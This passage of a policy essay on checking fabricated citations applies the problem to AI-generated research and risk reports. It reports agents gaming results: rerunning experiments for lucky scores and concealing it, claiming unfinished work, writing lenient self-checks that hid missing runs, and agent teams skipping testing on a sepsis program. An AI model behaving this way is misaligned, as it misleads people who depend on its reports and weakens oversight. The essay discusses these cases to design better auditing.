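A client can also reward people who find errors and let those with the right knowledge report them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, industry regulators 13% and the media 13%. Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is responsible for catching such frauds, exposed only 7%. Analysts, short sellers, competitors and others exposed most of the rest.

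Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under an American law, someone who reports fraud against the federal government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. This is most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the reward led to more frivolous lawsuits.

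The employees needed some compensation. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. A junior consultant who reports a partner's invented sources would face similar risks. But when the work is confidential, only people at the firm or its client can report a problem, so protecting and rewarding employees may be the only way to raise q without an audit.

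Courts already reward opposing lawyers by making the other side pay their fees. In January 2026, a federal court in Georgia awarded defendants $10,000 in a case with non-existent citations, according to Frank Unstructured's *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025). Scholars and reporters who find errors in consultancy reports get nothing from the producer. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that maintaining his database of court cases was "starting to feel a bit too much".

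A bounty would pay readers for each confirmed false citation. Suppose that one report in 20 contains a fabricated source and a reader values their time at A$50 an hour. Looking up a report's 140 references takes almost five hours, so a reader choosing reports at random would need a bounty of about A$4,700 to break even. If software cut the work to 15 minutes per report, a bounty of A$250 would be enough.

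Cheap software would also produce many trivial or mistaken complaints. If 2% of citations are false, about five of every six that Opus 4.8 flags would be sound, and a bounty hunter might report them all. Software security has already had this problem. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because so many submissions were worthless and written by AI.

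A client could require bounty hunters to pay a small deposit and return it only if the complaint holds up. It could pay more for a source that contradicts the claim it is cited for, and nothing for a wrong page number or a misspelt name. To stop an employee from planting an error and sharing the bounty with a friend, the client should keep the bounty well below what the producer loses when an error is found and bar anyone connected with the report from claiming it.

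### The remedies compared

The producer's expected loss on a report that contains an error is q times L, so a large penalty does little when almost nobody checks. If L is A$1 million and q is 0.1%, the expected loss is A$1,000. If L is the A$97,587 that Deloitte refunded and q is 18%, the expected loss is about A$17,600. Governments that have already tightened their contracts would therefore gain most from spending a little on audits.

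| Remedy | What it changes | Who pays | How a producer can get round it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying citations | L, if judges punish more often | Producer | Sign without checking | Weak; cases rose under earlier orders, but so did AI use |
| Disclosing AI use | q, if the reader then checks | Producer and reader | Say nothing | No measured effect on errors |
| Links or attached copies | Forces a lookup; raises q | Producer | Fabricate the copy, or cite a real source that doesn't support the claim | New York judges can require links; no measured effect |
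| Payment held back | L | Producer | Rely on the client not to look | Deloitte's refund, after outsiders found the errors |
| Suspension from government work | L | Producer, and clients who need it | Become hard to replace | McNair introduced new checks; no measured effect on errors |
| AI exclusions in insurance | L | Producer, or the client if the producer can't pay | Blame human error | None yet |
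| Random audits | q | Client | Cite fewer sources | Olken's experiment with Indonesian roads |
| Central choice and payment of auditors | How far q reflects real errors | All clients, through a levy | Persuade the auditor, if nobody repeats the checks | Gujarat experiment: more honest audits and less pollution |
| Fee awards and bounties | q | Losing side or client | Keep the document confidential | Employees exposed more fraud where the law rewarded them |

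## What this means for AI-made research and for AI companies

AI agents, models that run programs and search files on their own, can now write a research paper from start to finish. The person who asked for the paper may be the first human to read it, and therefore its only human reviewer. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise work that is too plentiful or too difficult for the supervisor to check in full. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that Amodei and colleagues raised this problem for AI in 2016.

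A ministry that buys a consultant's report usually pays if the document looks sound. Likewise, a model can earn a high rating in training for a fabricated citation if the rater doesn't open the sources.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A court can fine a law firm for its errors, and clients can leave it. A model has no money or clients to lose, so the producer's loss (L) has no direct effect on it. Its behaviour depends on what its developer rewarded in training. If graders miss an error during training, they reward it, and the model may make it more often.

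Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, so a model can put errors in far more briefs than one careless lawyer can. If lawyers used GPT-5.1 to draft 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and 6.57% of the citations were false, the briefs would contain about 1,300 false citations.

This uniformity also makes models easier to audit. A random sample of 200 citations from those briefs would give a fair estimate of the error rate in all of them, whereas a sample from one law firm reveals little about the next. The developer can then retrain the model once, which isn't possible with a thousand lawyers. Agents can also keep a full log of what they ran and the results, which Deloitte's client never had.

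### Research that took specialists to fault

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

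The models' write-ups made the results look better. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 described the reruns in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention them in its write-up at all.

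Epoch's researchers found this by checking every result and reading the logs. They also had to know the earlier literature, because both write-ups barely acknowledged the existing methods they drew on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorised. Its write-up did not mention the source, so a cite-check would have missed the borrowing.

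*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two of the researchers' own unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

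The original authors then graded the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had rated early drafts favorably. K&L Gates did something similar when it removed only the two citations a judge had queried. Both responded inadequately to an adequate warning. It is less clear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer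 that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. An audit that only traced the numbers to their sources might have passed both papers, although neither answered its research question. Recognizing that failure required graders who had spent months on the same question, and the grading took them days, which is why the study covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

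AI research looks much stronger when a test can settle whether it worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception. Public benchmarks measure these faults, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used.

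Most commissioned work has no benchmark to check it against. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and judged them by the standards Epoch sets for people. The best models scored 65% on average. An employer would still need someone who could recognise the inadequate parts.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

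Experts cannot spend days on every paper, so *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked them to write down their standards in advance. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15. GPT-6 Astra then graded the 135 resulting papers against the scientists' conditions, with access to the code and logs.

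No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty test. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty test on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the grader.

The researchers read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one, Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included only one setting. Fable 5 then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing.

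In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined 256 numbers in 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. They are the numerical equivalent of a misrepresented source, and a simple lookup catches them just as poorly. A check that only tested whether the number appeared in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

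Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the text around a number fits the number's source. Human readers agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals. But it approved only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were sound too. The program can therefore reduce how much people have to read, but a missing approval is not grounds for accusing anyone.

They also regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company, which passed twice as many on honesty as GPT-6 Astra had. Both judges ranked the agents' makers in the same order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 114 failures, which might have been much lower with a different judge.

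### Teams of agents that check less

Some developers divide a job among several agents, as a consultancy divides it among staff. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

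The agents were told to produce a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which one to give up.

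Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychologists' studies of bystanders who leave an emergency to someone else. The table shows the improvement over an ordinary team across all five models, and how much of that improvement these three behaviours statistically explain.

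| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (may be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. It did not make agents test more, so it probably made each of them more cautious in their own part of the program.

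Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another and having the manager review everything. Even reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system did not consistently close the gap. Similarly, a second and third lawyer at Butler Snow added little because each left the citations to someone else. A firm could copy the remedy by naming one person to check every source, with the power to stop delivery.

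The result was less clear on a second task, recommending news articles, where the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points and the three behaviours explained less of it. In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients, including one that wanted to get round sanctions. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. Another Claude model did the scoring.

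All the models came from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. The study also treats the single agent's choice as correct, although a team that treats fewer patients better meets the other goal of saving money. Even if that objection is right, a team that never runs the program it built is still at fault.

### Rewarding a model for finding faults

A consultancy report has no opposing side to look for its errors, but an AI system could fill that role. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker model judges between them. In critique, a simpler method, one model gives an answer and another points out its faults. Either way, the judge can concentrate on the disputed points. If a critic objects that a quotation on page 58 is not in the court judgment, the judge has to open one source instead of 140.

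Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem, summarised in *The Oversight Game*, that if both sides of a debate argue perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an impossibly long time. Real models do not argue perfectly, so the theorem doesn't settle whether debate works in practice.

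*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues its case with no opponent, on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. The weaker judge did better with debate when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate brought no benefit in two pairings of models, where the judge checked much less once a critic had joined and treated the objection as one more opinion. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

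People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used expert-level questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges correct their answers, especially judges who were unsure at the start. Among weaker models, the effect ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more often right, so a client could send a specialist only the cases where judges remain unsure.

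Debaters may also tailor their positions to the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described outlook over the one they had leaned towards. The second speaker had a significant advantage. Models were more persuasive when arguing for the position they already leaned towards, which is encouraging if that position is usually right. But in direct comparisons, their arguments against that position were rated clearer and more relevant.

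In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers apparently missed fabricated quotations in a case they could win anyway. A model trained to criticise another model's work could likewise learn to overlook errors it doesn't need to find, if it is rewarded only for winning. A developer who wants a complete list of errors would do better to reward the critic for each confirmed error and penalise false alarms. The critic should also come from a different company from the writer, since models share many errors. Someone must still check the critic's claims, which is easy if a cited book doesn't exist but hard if the alleged fault is a poor choice of experiment.

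### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies also produce expert documents. Opposing lawyers found Anthropic's false reference in *Concord v. Anthropic* because they had reason to look it up. Few outsiders could check companies' reports on the dangers of their own models in the same way, because much of the evidence is internal.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this section of the report.

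Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of them had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no, so the survey did not quite support Anthropic's claim.

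METR had larger objections to the survey itself. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. Anthropic also followed up selectively with employees whose answers implied more risk. Employees who gave reassuring answers might also have misread the question, but the follow-up would not have revealed it.

METR (2026) thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low, but it agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. METR's agreement is more informative than Deloitte's assurance that its own findings still held, because METR had evidence from outside the report it was reviewing.

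The reviewers saw the survey questions, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring and an internal review of the report, but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. The internal review had not kept the miscount out of the published version.

METR and Anthropic arranged the review between themselves as a pilot, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR's account does not mention payment or any outside body that assigned the reviewer. Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared.

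METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount, so it wrote one review of the original report and another of the report as it would read after the changes. It published both and recommended the first. Readers can therefore see what was wrong, unlike readers of Deloitte's corrected report.

### The case for independent auditors

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for regular, industry-wide outside assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. The miscount supports this. A scholar like Chris Rudge can recognise a false book title, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the unanswered question without seeing the survey data. The company also had an interest in the reassuring reading, even if the error was innocent.

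Companies object that outsiders might leak valuable or dangerous information. This justifies removing specific passages, but a general veto goes much further. METR wants future agreements to let companies only remove passages. The companies in METR's joint report could not block its publication, although METR says the pilot was not built to provide robust accountability. By contrast, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

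Cost is a weaker objection. METR received the internal material on 6 March and delivered its two reviews on 27 April. If four people had worked full-time for those seven weeks at $300 an hour, the bill would have been about $336,000. That is a lot for one section of a report but little compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Many people with that expertise who also understand AI probably work for the developers. A central fund could pay auditors and assign them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, but random assignment achieves little if only one or two organisations are qualified.

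But some of the work doesn't require rare expertise. Anyone who can read a spreadsheet can check a claim about a survey against the responses. Suppose a risk report makes 50 factual claims about internal evidence and five are wrong. An auditor who checks ten at random against the underlying records has a 69% chance of finding at least one error. Companies could accept such audits now and leave the scarce specialists to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
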